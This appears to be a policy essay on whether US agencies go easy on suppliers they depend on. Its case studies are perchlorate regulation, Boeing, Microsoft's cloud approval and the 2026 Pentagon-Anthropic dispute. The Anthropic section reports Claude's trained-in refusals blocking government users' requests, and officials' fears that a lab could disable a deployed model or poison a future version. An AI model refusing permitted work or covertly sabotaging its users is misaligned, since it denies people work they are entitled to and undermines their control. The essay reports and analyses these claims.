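| 2006 | Massachusetts | 2 | Enforceable limit |
| 2007 | California | 6 | Enforceable limit |
| 2008 | EPA | 15 | Non-binding advisory |
| 2019 | EPA | 56 (alternatives 18 and 90) | Proposed limit, withdrawn in 2020 |
| 2026 | EPA | 20, 40 or 80 | Proposed limit |

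In January 2026 the EPA tried again to regulate perchlorate. Its *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Perchlorate* (2026) proposed a non-enforceable health goal of 20 ppb. A fact sheet for water suppliers (EPA, 2026) lists 20, 40 or 80 ppb as the enforceable limits under consideration. The agency would have preferred to set no limit because of the cost, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Protests Its Own Proposal to Limit Perchlorate in Water* (2026). A court-approved agreement gives the EPA until May 21, 2027 to sign a final rule, according to its *Perchlorate in Drinking Water*.

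It is still unclear how much the delay has harmed the public. *Comments of Natural Resources Defense Council* (2026) argues that the health goal should be zero, or failing that no more than 0.2 to 1 ppb. If NRDC is right, the 2002 draft was roughly correct, and the Pentagon helped delay a sound rule by a generation. If the EPA's present figure is right, the draft was about twenty times too strict, and the objections led to a better number. Carpenter and Moss want critics to define the public interest before they allege capture, but the two sides here disagree about that definition.

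The Pentagon had an obvious financial motive of its own, apart from any wish to protect its suppliers. A drinking-water limit applies to water utilities and does not ban the making of rocket fuel, but federal and state officials often use such limits to decide how thoroughly a polluter must clean up a contaminated site. A limit of 1 ppb instead of 24.5 would have meant cleaning up many more sites, at greater expense for each. Some of those sites were the Pentagon's own bases. Others belonged to contractors, but defense contracts often let companies pass environmental costs back to the government, so the Pentagon would have paid part of those bills too.

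Perchlorate is a weak test of supplier dependence because the Pentagon was acting like a polluter that faced a large bill. The military did depend on perchlorate, as it had few other ways to fuel its solid rockets, and by the early 2000s a single American company made nearly all of the rocket-grade supply. But there was little reason to think that this company would stop selling because of a rule for water utilities. In the earlier example, s, the chance that the supplier slows down or withdraws, would have been close to zero.

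The Pentagon's influence is also hard to trace after 2005. It helped to send the 2002 draft to outside review, and the safe level rose as a result, but the later decisions have more ordinary explanations. Two of the three choices not to regulate came from Republican administrations that disliked expensive rules. By 2020 the problem had also shrunk, partly because Massachusetts and California had made their water systems deal with it and because of a large clean-up in Nevada. A Democratic administration later let the 2020 decision stand and defended it on scientific grounds.

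The two states are the closest thing to a comparison group. Their regulators had the same research as the EPA but did not have to buy missiles or pay for military clean-up. Both states set limits well below the federal figure, even though California had a large defense industry. But they are also among the states most inclined to regulate pollution of any kind, so the comparison cannot show whether they set lower limits because their regulators were independent of the Pentagon or because they favor strict rules in general. State AI laws present the same problem. The perchlorate case does show that the Pentagon will contest a health rule that threatens its budget. It would have had the same reason to contest this one if it had made all of its own rocket fuel.

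## Penalties and security rules for contractors that are hard to replace: Boeing and Microsoft

AT&T needed the Pentagon to intervene on its behalf because a different department was suing it. With most contractors, the agency that depends on the supplier also has a say in punishing it. If the Air Force catches a rocket maker cheating, it has to choose between excluding the company and launching its satellites on time. Boeing faced penalties of this kind in 2003 and a criminal prosecution from 2021. Microsoft's case is closer to the AI question because it involved a security requirement for a product that agencies were already using.

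### Suspension, debarment and waivers

The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Legal Mechanisms Whereby the Government Can Hold Contractors Accountable* sorts the government's remedies into rights under a contract and actions outside it. Excluding a company from new federal contracts is among the harshest actions outside the contract. A suspension is temporary and normally lasts while an investigation or court case continues, while a debarment has a fixed term, usually no more than three years. Both generally apply across the government, though agencies can let existing contracts continue.

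In law, exclusion protects the government and does not punish the company. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2022) describes debarment this way in a study that Congress ordered on excluding more companies for labor violations. Officials therefore ask whether they can trust a company now, and a contractor can earn its way back by replacing managers and tightening its controls. (The supply-chain risk designation that the administration applied to Anthropic is a separate power.)

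An agency can also waive an exclusion if it has a compelling reason to keep buying from the contractor, and a waiver is easier to justify when the contractor is hard to replace.

### Boeing's rocket business

In 1998 Boeing and Lockheed Martin competed to launch military satellites under the Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle programme, and Boeing won most of the launches. An Air Force inquiry later found that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's proprietary documents during the competition. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing rocket units and three former employees. The suspension would still apply to the units after any reorganisation, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results*.

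It also moved launches from Boeing to Lockheed. Spaceflight Now's *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket* puts the loss at seven, while Satellite Today's *Air Force Lifts Boeing Rocket Suspension* (2005) reports that Boeing's total fell from 20 to 12.

The Air Force soon had to make exceptions. It waived the suspension once in August. It also had a spy satellite to launch from Vandenberg, on the California coast, in 2005, and only Boeing could do the job. The Air Force had promised to help Lockheed build a $220 million launch pad on the West Coast, but nobody expected it to be ready in time, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003). On September 30 the Air Force gave Boeing the launch under a "compelling need exception", according to its announcement, reproduced in U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *Air Force Awards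 Final EELV Buy II* (2003).

In December the Air Force bought another spy satellite launch, this time from Cape Canaveral. Lockheed could handle that launch and got the contract without competition because Boeing was ineligible (U.S. Air Force, *Officials announce EELV contract award*, 2003).

The two launches are unusually easy to compare because the company, the offence and the responsible officials were the same, and the awards came ten weeks apart. Rivals could replace almost none of the capability in California (r of about zero in the worked example's terms) and almost all of it in Florida (r of about one). The Air Force waived its ban in California, where it had no other supplier, and enforced it in Florida, where it did. Two launches cannot establish a general rule, but they show the effect of dependence more directly than most cases do.

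The penalty on Boeing was still considerable. The Air Force had meant the suspension to last 60 to 90 days, according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*, but it lasted 20 months, which Jablonski, in *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*, calls the longest for a major defense contractor. A second scandal probably helped prolong it. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, had negotiated a job at Boeing while overseeing its contracts, and she went to prison for it.

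Peter Teets, the acting Air Force secretary, lifted the ban in March 2005. He said Boeing had taken significant steps to correct its past conduct, and he also called it imperative to have two proven launch systems. AFP's *US Air Force Lifts Ban On Boeing In Satellite Launches* (2005) adds that he reserved the right to restore the suspension if prosecutors indicted the company. Boeing returned in time to compete for the next large batch of 18 to 24 launches. The Air Force did penalize Boeing, but its dependence on the company helped determine where the penalty applied and gave it a reason to end the penalty.

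### The 737 MAX prosecution

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in 2018 and one in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by concealing safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. At the same time, the department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid penalties and compensation and improved its compliance.

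In 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. That deal fell through when Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve it (Fortune, 2025). On May 29, 2025 the Department of Justice, by then under the Trump administration, signed a new agreement not to prosecute (*United States v. Boeing Company*). The Fifth Circuit (2026), which later reviewed the case on appeal, put Boeing's fines at $1.1 billion, including money for the victims' families and for Boeing's own safety and compliance work.

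O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he doubted that the deal served the public interest. According to FlightGlobal, he agreed with the families' lawyers that it did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe, but he thought he had no authority to refuse. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on March 31, 2026, holding that the federal victims' rights law does not give victims an unlimited right to appeal when prosecutors drop a case (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). In April, the families asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

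Boeing's defense work came up mainly with the guilty plea. A conviction could have given agencies grounds to debar the company, and in July 2024 the Pentagon said it would study the plea deal before deciding how to protect the government. The 2025 agreement involved no conviction, so the Pentagon did not have to make that decision. Two months earlier, President Trump had announced that Boeing would build the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter jet.

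The timing is weak evidence that the military's needs saved Boeing, though it looks suspicious. No letter like the one Charles Wilson signed for AT&T in 1953 has come to light. The Justice Department's explanation was that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it further punishment. That was a real risk, because in 2022 a jury had acquitted a former Boeing chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged over the MAX. But Boeing had accepted the government's account of the facts in 2021 and had been ready to plead guilty in 2024, so the case can hardly have been hopeless. O'Connor found that the department had not acted in bad faith.

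The Pentagon needed Boeing throughout these years, so that dependence cannot explain why prosecutors demanded a guilty plea in 2024 and dropped the demand in 2025. A new administration is the more obvious explanation, as it was for AT&T in 1953. Boeing was also a major exporter and employer, and the only American maker of large airliners, so any government would have had reasons to avoid crippling it even if it had done no defense work.

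The FAA, whose job was safety, imposed the costliest measure when it grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019. Before the crashes, it had let Boeing employees do much of the plane's certification work. If that was regulatory capture, it did not depend on defense contracts.

### Microsoft's security failures

In the summer of 2023, Chinese government hackers broke into Microsoft's online email service and read the messages of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, reported in April 2024 that the hack was preventable, that a cascade of avoidable errors was to blame, and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul (quoted in Schneier 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). Writing as a member of the board, Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review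 Board*, traced the failure to business decisions that had given security too low a priority, but credited Microsoft with a significant effort to improve.

The board could recommend changes but could not fine anyone or exclude a supplier. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members along with those of the Homeland Security Department's other advisory committees. By then a different government office had approved another Microsoft cloud product.

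### How Microsoft's government cloud won approval

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is a small office that reviews the security of cloud services for the whole government. It is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency. The investigative news organisation ProPublica used internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors to reconstruct FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a package of Microsoft services for sensitive government data.

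The Justice Department first had its own evaluation done, as the rules allowed, and began using GCC High in early 2020. The product then went to FedRAMP for a final review. Reviewers wanted diagrams of how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. Some of them told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with the email service alone. Over the next three years, the reviewers spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but never got diagrams they considered adequate.

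According to a former reviewer, two of the outside firms that Microsoft paid to assess the product, Coalfire and Kratos, also told FedRAMP privately that they could not get enough information from Microsoft to assess it properly. Kratos says that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not comment.

After the Chinese hack in 2023, the White House's chief information security officer called FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad. Conrad understood from the call that the White House would back him if he stood firm. That October, he ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over.

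Microsoft turned to its customer, the Justice Department, for help. An official there told ProPublica that John Bergin, the company's representative, pushed the department to use its influence with FedRAMP. At a meeting that December, Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, sided with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work. She had approved GCC High and would have been accountable if hackers breached it. Withdrawing the product would also have been expensive and technically difficult.

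By 2024 other agencies were using GCC High, and so were defense companies such as Boeing. The Pentagon required its contractors to use cloud products that met FedRAMP's standards, and some contractors began to fear they were breaking this rule. Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a different team. The team managed to examine only two of the many services in the package, but found fundamental problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions for continued oversight, and warned agencies of unknown risks in an accompanying report. In its written summary, the team said that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already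 using GCC-H" and that conditional approval was better value.

Microsoft says it gave FedRAMP comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions. It also says it never received the feedback in the team's summary. Bergin blamed FedRAMP for the long dispute, saying it had no standard for the diagrams and should have taken its complaints to the assessors. Rogers said through Microsoft that FedRAMP had improperly dismissed the Justice Department's extensive evaluation. The GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but it defended FedRAMP's work in general and said the programme now has stronger oversight. It added that FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. White House guidance from 2024 had called for an expert programme that could check cloud companies' security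 claims.

The Microsoft case is stronger evidence for the critics' claim than either Boeing case. The reviewers recorded the agencies' dependence as a reason for approval, which makes it more than a plausible motive. The requirement was also demanding enough to test the claim, since Microsoft had trouble meeting it.

Other factors besides dependence also had an influence. FedRAMP had too few staff for its workload, and Rogers had her own reputation to protect. Microsoft's lobbying also meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the company act deliberately, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the agencies' dependence. The White House was pressing FedRAMP to be stricter. As with AT&T, different parts of the government wanted opposite things, but this time the side that depended on the supplier won.

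These agencies' dependence on GCC High grew during the review. In 2020 the Justice Department had only just adopted it, so refusing approval would have caused fairly little disruption. The rules let other agencies adopt it while the review dragged on, and every new user made a refusal more disruptive. Microsoft thus gained from a delay that its own incomplete answers had helped cause. A government could avoid this problem by barring wider use until the review ends, though agencies would then wait longer for useful technology.

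In July 2025, after the approval, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The company had a similar arrangement for GCC High, and its written security plan for the Justice Department had not mentioned foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers for government systems.

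The Justice Department can sue contractors that misrepresent their security, but it is also one of Microsoft's customers. ProPublica found no public sign of such a case against the company.

### Fewer suppliers and former officials

The Pentagon has fewer companies to choose from than it once did. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of large aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to 5. That figure comes from a 2002 commission and covers the 1990s, though people often quote it as a recent trend. The Pentagon's counts of contractors for particular weapons fell over the same period.

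| US suppliers of | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Across all ten categories that the Pentagon lists, the counts of contractors add up to 62 in 1990, 31 in 1998 and 25 in 2020, with companies that make several kinds of weapon counted more than once. Most of the decline took place before 1998. The 2020 launch figure leaves out SpaceX, which had been launching military satellites since 2017 and is an example of how a market can recover when a capable new company enters.

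The Pentagon reports no strong link between consolidation and higher prices, but it warns of supply risks and weaker incentives for contractors to perform well. It also promised to help the antitrust agencies when a merger threatens its interests. The Pentagon had wanted to keep a single supplier intact in the Bell cases, but by 2022 it had learned the disadvantages of having too few suppliers.

Contractors also hire many of the officials who used to buy from them. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easier on it, and a former official can lobby old colleagues. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, matched Pentagon personnel records with tax and company data. Its *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials in 2019 who had left the Pentagon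 since 2014.

The 14 companies employed 1.7% of the 100,660 such officials who had left in those years, compared with 2.5% of other former military and civilian staff. Senior officials were less likely than their subordinates to be working for these firms, although one general can matter more than hundreds of technicians. An earlier GAO review found 2,435 former officials at 52 contractors in 2006 and estimated that at least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies. The two totals do not show a trend, because GAO looked at far fewer companies in the later review.

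Neither count measures whether anyone got lenient treatment. Microsoft's hiring is also weak evidence of what caused earlier government decisions. The company hired Rogers in 2025, and it also hired Lisa Monaco, who as deputy attorney general had launched a campaign against contractors with poor cybersecurity. Microsoft denies any connection between Rogers's hiring and the approval of GCC High, and says that Monaco does not work on federal contracts.

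### What studies of enforcement have found

A good test would compare penalties for contractors with penalties for similar firms that don't sell to the government, then check whether the contractors with the fewest rivals received the lightest penalties. Such studies are rare, and the closest evidence is mixed.

In *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) examined firms that whistleblowers had accused of defrauding the government. Agencies replaced about 14% of their cost-plus contracts with these firms, which reimburse a company's costs and are harder to monitor, with fixed-price ones, but did not reduce the total value of the firms' contracts. When a case ended in a settlement, they cut that value by about 15%. Agencies thus seem to respond to misconduct gradually. But these figures are averages across accused firms and cannot show how the government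 treats a firm that has no rivals.

Other evidence suggests that government purchasing can improve a company's behavior. *Government Procurement and Corporate Environmental Policies* concludes that the government plays an important part in disciplining firms' environmental misconduct, and it rules out lower economic activity and financial constraints as explanations. This supports the optimists' argument about leverage, at least for suppliers the government could do without.

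Workplace safety penalties reveal little about whether regulators are lenient with contractors. Staff of the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labor policy, found that companies with federal contracts in 2012 accounted for almost half of the initial penalty dollars that safety inspectors had assessed. Critics cite this as proof that the government rewards lawbreakers, but it also shows that inspectors were willing to propose large fines for government suppliers. Judging whether contractors were treated leniently would require knowing how many workers they employed, how dangerous the work was and how often inspectors visited.

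GAO faced similar limits when it reviewed 192 companies with Pentagon manufacturing or construction contracts. Inspectors had visited 106 of them over five years and cited 83, but GAO could not tell from the data whether the violations occurred during defense work.

Debarment is rare even for companies that should be easy to replace. On federal service contracts, which cover work such as cleaning and security, the Labor Department debarred violators in only 2% of the cases in which it found lawbreaking. The figure comes from a GAO finding cited by the Center for American Progress Action, a left-leaning advocacy group. A low debarment rate among weapons makers would therefore not prove that officials spare them because the military needs them. Officials may dislike using so severe a penalty on any company.

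### When sparing a supplier is the right decision

A government that waives a penalty or security rule for a sole supplier may be serving the public. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a waiver that serves the public is not capture, no matter how much the company gains.

The Vandenberg waiver is a good example. Boeing had cheated a competitor, but the stolen documents did not make its rockets dangerous. Refusing to use Boeing would not have undone the offence, and it would have delayed a satellite the government considered critical. The Air Force limited the waiver to one launch, explained it in public and helped Lockheed build a pad so that it could choose between launch providers later.

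FedRAMP's decision is harder to defend on the same grounds. Its reviewers worried about harm the product itself might cause in the future. They could not tell how large the risk was, so they had no firm basis for calling approval the better value. There was a case for letting existing users keep GCC High, especially since the Justice Department thought it was better than the government's old data centres. But a general approval also helped Microsoft win new customers, who did not yet depend on the product. FedRAMP could have let current users continue and barred new ones until Microsoft answered its questions, although that would have created difficulties for the Pentagon's contractors.

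An agency can have a defensible reason for every waiver it grants and still end up with suppliers that ignore its rules, because companies learn to expect waivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying a rule costs a company 10, that the government catches violators 30% of the time, and that exclusion would cost the company 50. Breaking the rule then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the company obeys. If the company expects a waiver half the time, the expected cost falls to 7.5, and breaking the rule becomes cheaper than obeying it.

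A government can reduce this problem by using penalties it can carry out without losing what it needs from the supplier. Moving launches to Lockheed hurt Boeing, but the Air Force could still reach orbit. An agency can also use fines and fixed-price contracts to punish a supplier while still buying from it. These penalties are easier to use when a second supplier is ready. According to Toh and Mullins, the military sometimes relies so heavily on a single technology vendor that it has little room to move to a more secure platform.

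## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Boeing and Microsoft both benefited from officials' reluctance to do without them. In early 2026, however, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, a supplier it was still using on classified networks. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The company won most of its case in one court and lost outright in another. The litigation has made public an unusual amount about the Pentagon's side of the relationship.

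### Claude on classified networks

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Toh and Mullins note that Anthropic's models were the first the military deployed on classified networks. Most of what is known about the relationship comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out largely undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The July 2025 contract was to run for two years.

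Claude Gov had fewer usage restrictions than the commercial product. Customers could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but its terms banned mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare from the start. These bans were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see what the military did with the model or technically block a forbidden use. Pentagon officials knew about the terms when they cleared the company and recorded no security concern about them.

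### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept the two bans.

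On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a new AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract to buy AI services. After that, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a rule for all suppliers.

Anthropic justified its surveillance ban by arguing that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, so the military could legally collect far more about Americans than anyone intended. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Better models might fix the reliability problem, but they would probably make the surveillance problem worse, because that problem comes from a gap in the law.

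Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

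These threats are hard to reconcile. One treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the other as too important to lose.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to direct every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

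A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. In the same post, he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

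The supporting paperwork came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page risk memo March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft, saying "we are very close here". On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two supply-chain laws and sent a separate designation letter under each. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one law protects the defense industrial base and the other applies across federal procurement. Challenges under the procurement law go straight to the DC Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

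| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law enacted in 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | DC Circuit |
| Result | Lin struck the designation down on August 27, 2026 | A 2-1 panel upheld the designation on September 25, 2026 |

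Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them in August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as a law about covert attacks and did not think that openly insisting on contract terms made a company a potential saboteur.

Lin also found little support for the government's technical argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that a model does not change after deployment and that the company cannot access it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version instead. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could try the same thing, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to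 deploy it.

The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and the reasons it gave hurt its case. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised the risk. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. They had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating the contract.

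In her ruling, Lin objected to the penalties that went beyond choosing another vendor. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and she rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The DC Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

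In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Stanciuc (2026) summarises their reasons in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favors AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

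Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In the majority's view, the president and the defense secretary must weigh that danger against others.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", as reported by Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. Her dissent turned on the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she thought did not fit Anthropic. (Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that the company did fit it, but this must be a slip, since that would have been a reason to join the majority.)

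The difference in wording explains part of the split. A court that needs to find "an adversary" has to consider hostility, and Lin found no sign of any, while "any person" is easier to satisfy. But the judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Lin took the opacity of AI models as a reason to doubt that Anthropic was riskier than its competitors. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that the models' unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

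They also saw Claude's refusals differently. The example in Lin's ruling involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no evidence of malice or even carelessness. A refusal that a company trains into a model could still be dangerous in combat, whatever the company intended. This concern is real, but it applies to other labs' models too, and removing two sentences from a contract would not change the refusals trained into Claude.

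### Since the appeals ruling

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full DC Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

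The request was still pending in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal of Lin's March order has been on hold while both sides wait for the DC Circuit.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors and stops most of the agencies she ruled against from carrying out Trump's wider ban.

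Officials have sent conflicting signals about Anthropic's standing with the government. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company and the government were "in tune together". The next day, Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk" at the Pentagon and across the defense industry. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar: "It seems contradictory because it is." The Energy Department's top technology official had recently said that "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission had placed orders for it in May and July.

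The Pentagon has not been consistent either. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it that month, while the designation was in force. Amodei also met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. Lin cited these dealings as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models.

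### How hard it was to replace Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Another lab's product may do nearly as well for an employee who uses a chatbot to draft memos.

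Military users had a harder time. Toh and Mullins cite press reports that the armed forces were struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems, although those reports date from March, when the work had barely begun. Claude is one of the models inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, so replacing it there means changing a tool used in operations. Contractors' trade associations told Lin that their members had built Anthropic's technology into products they sold to the government and might have to re-engineer them. Some contractors didn't know what the rules required when Claude had helped produce their work.

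The phase-out period also shows some dependence. The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security and then arranged to keep using its product for six months. This resembles the Air Force's waiver for Boeing at Vandenberg, except that the Air Force publicly explained its reasons. It would have been strange for Pentagon officials to keep Claude on military networks for six more months if they had expected sabotage.

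In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on classified networks. It reportedly relies more on OpenAI now, and its newer deals appear to give it more control over how it uses the models, according to Toh and Mullins. In principle, these agreements make Claude easier to replace, but military staff still have to test each model on the tasks Claude was doing and learn that model's weaknesses.

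### What Anthropic stood to lose

The July 2025 contract could bring Anthropic at most $100 million a year on average. In court, the company estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's annual value. Most of the government's leverage therefore came from its power over Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the orders meant for them.

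Anthropic made the estimate while trying to prove harm. The government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring and its valuation had risen. Lin gave this evidence little weight because her March order had already suspended most of the penalties. Both sides could be right, since a company can grow fast and still lose large sales.

In the earlier example, a company gives in when refusing would hurt it more than complying. Anthropic refused even though it risked losing billions. It said that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so it may have valued them more than the money. It may also have doubted that the courts would let the government carry out the threat, or expected its stand to win over customers and employees. Whatever the reason, a government can threaten a lab with losses many times larger than its contract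 and still not get its way.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's central argument, as Michael put it afterwards, is that "you can't put the rules and the policies of the United States military" in one private company's hands. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change what the armed forces may lawfully do, but neither chose Amodei. The argument is also practical, because a commander under attack can hardly wait for a supplier to approve an exception to one of the bans. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed one.

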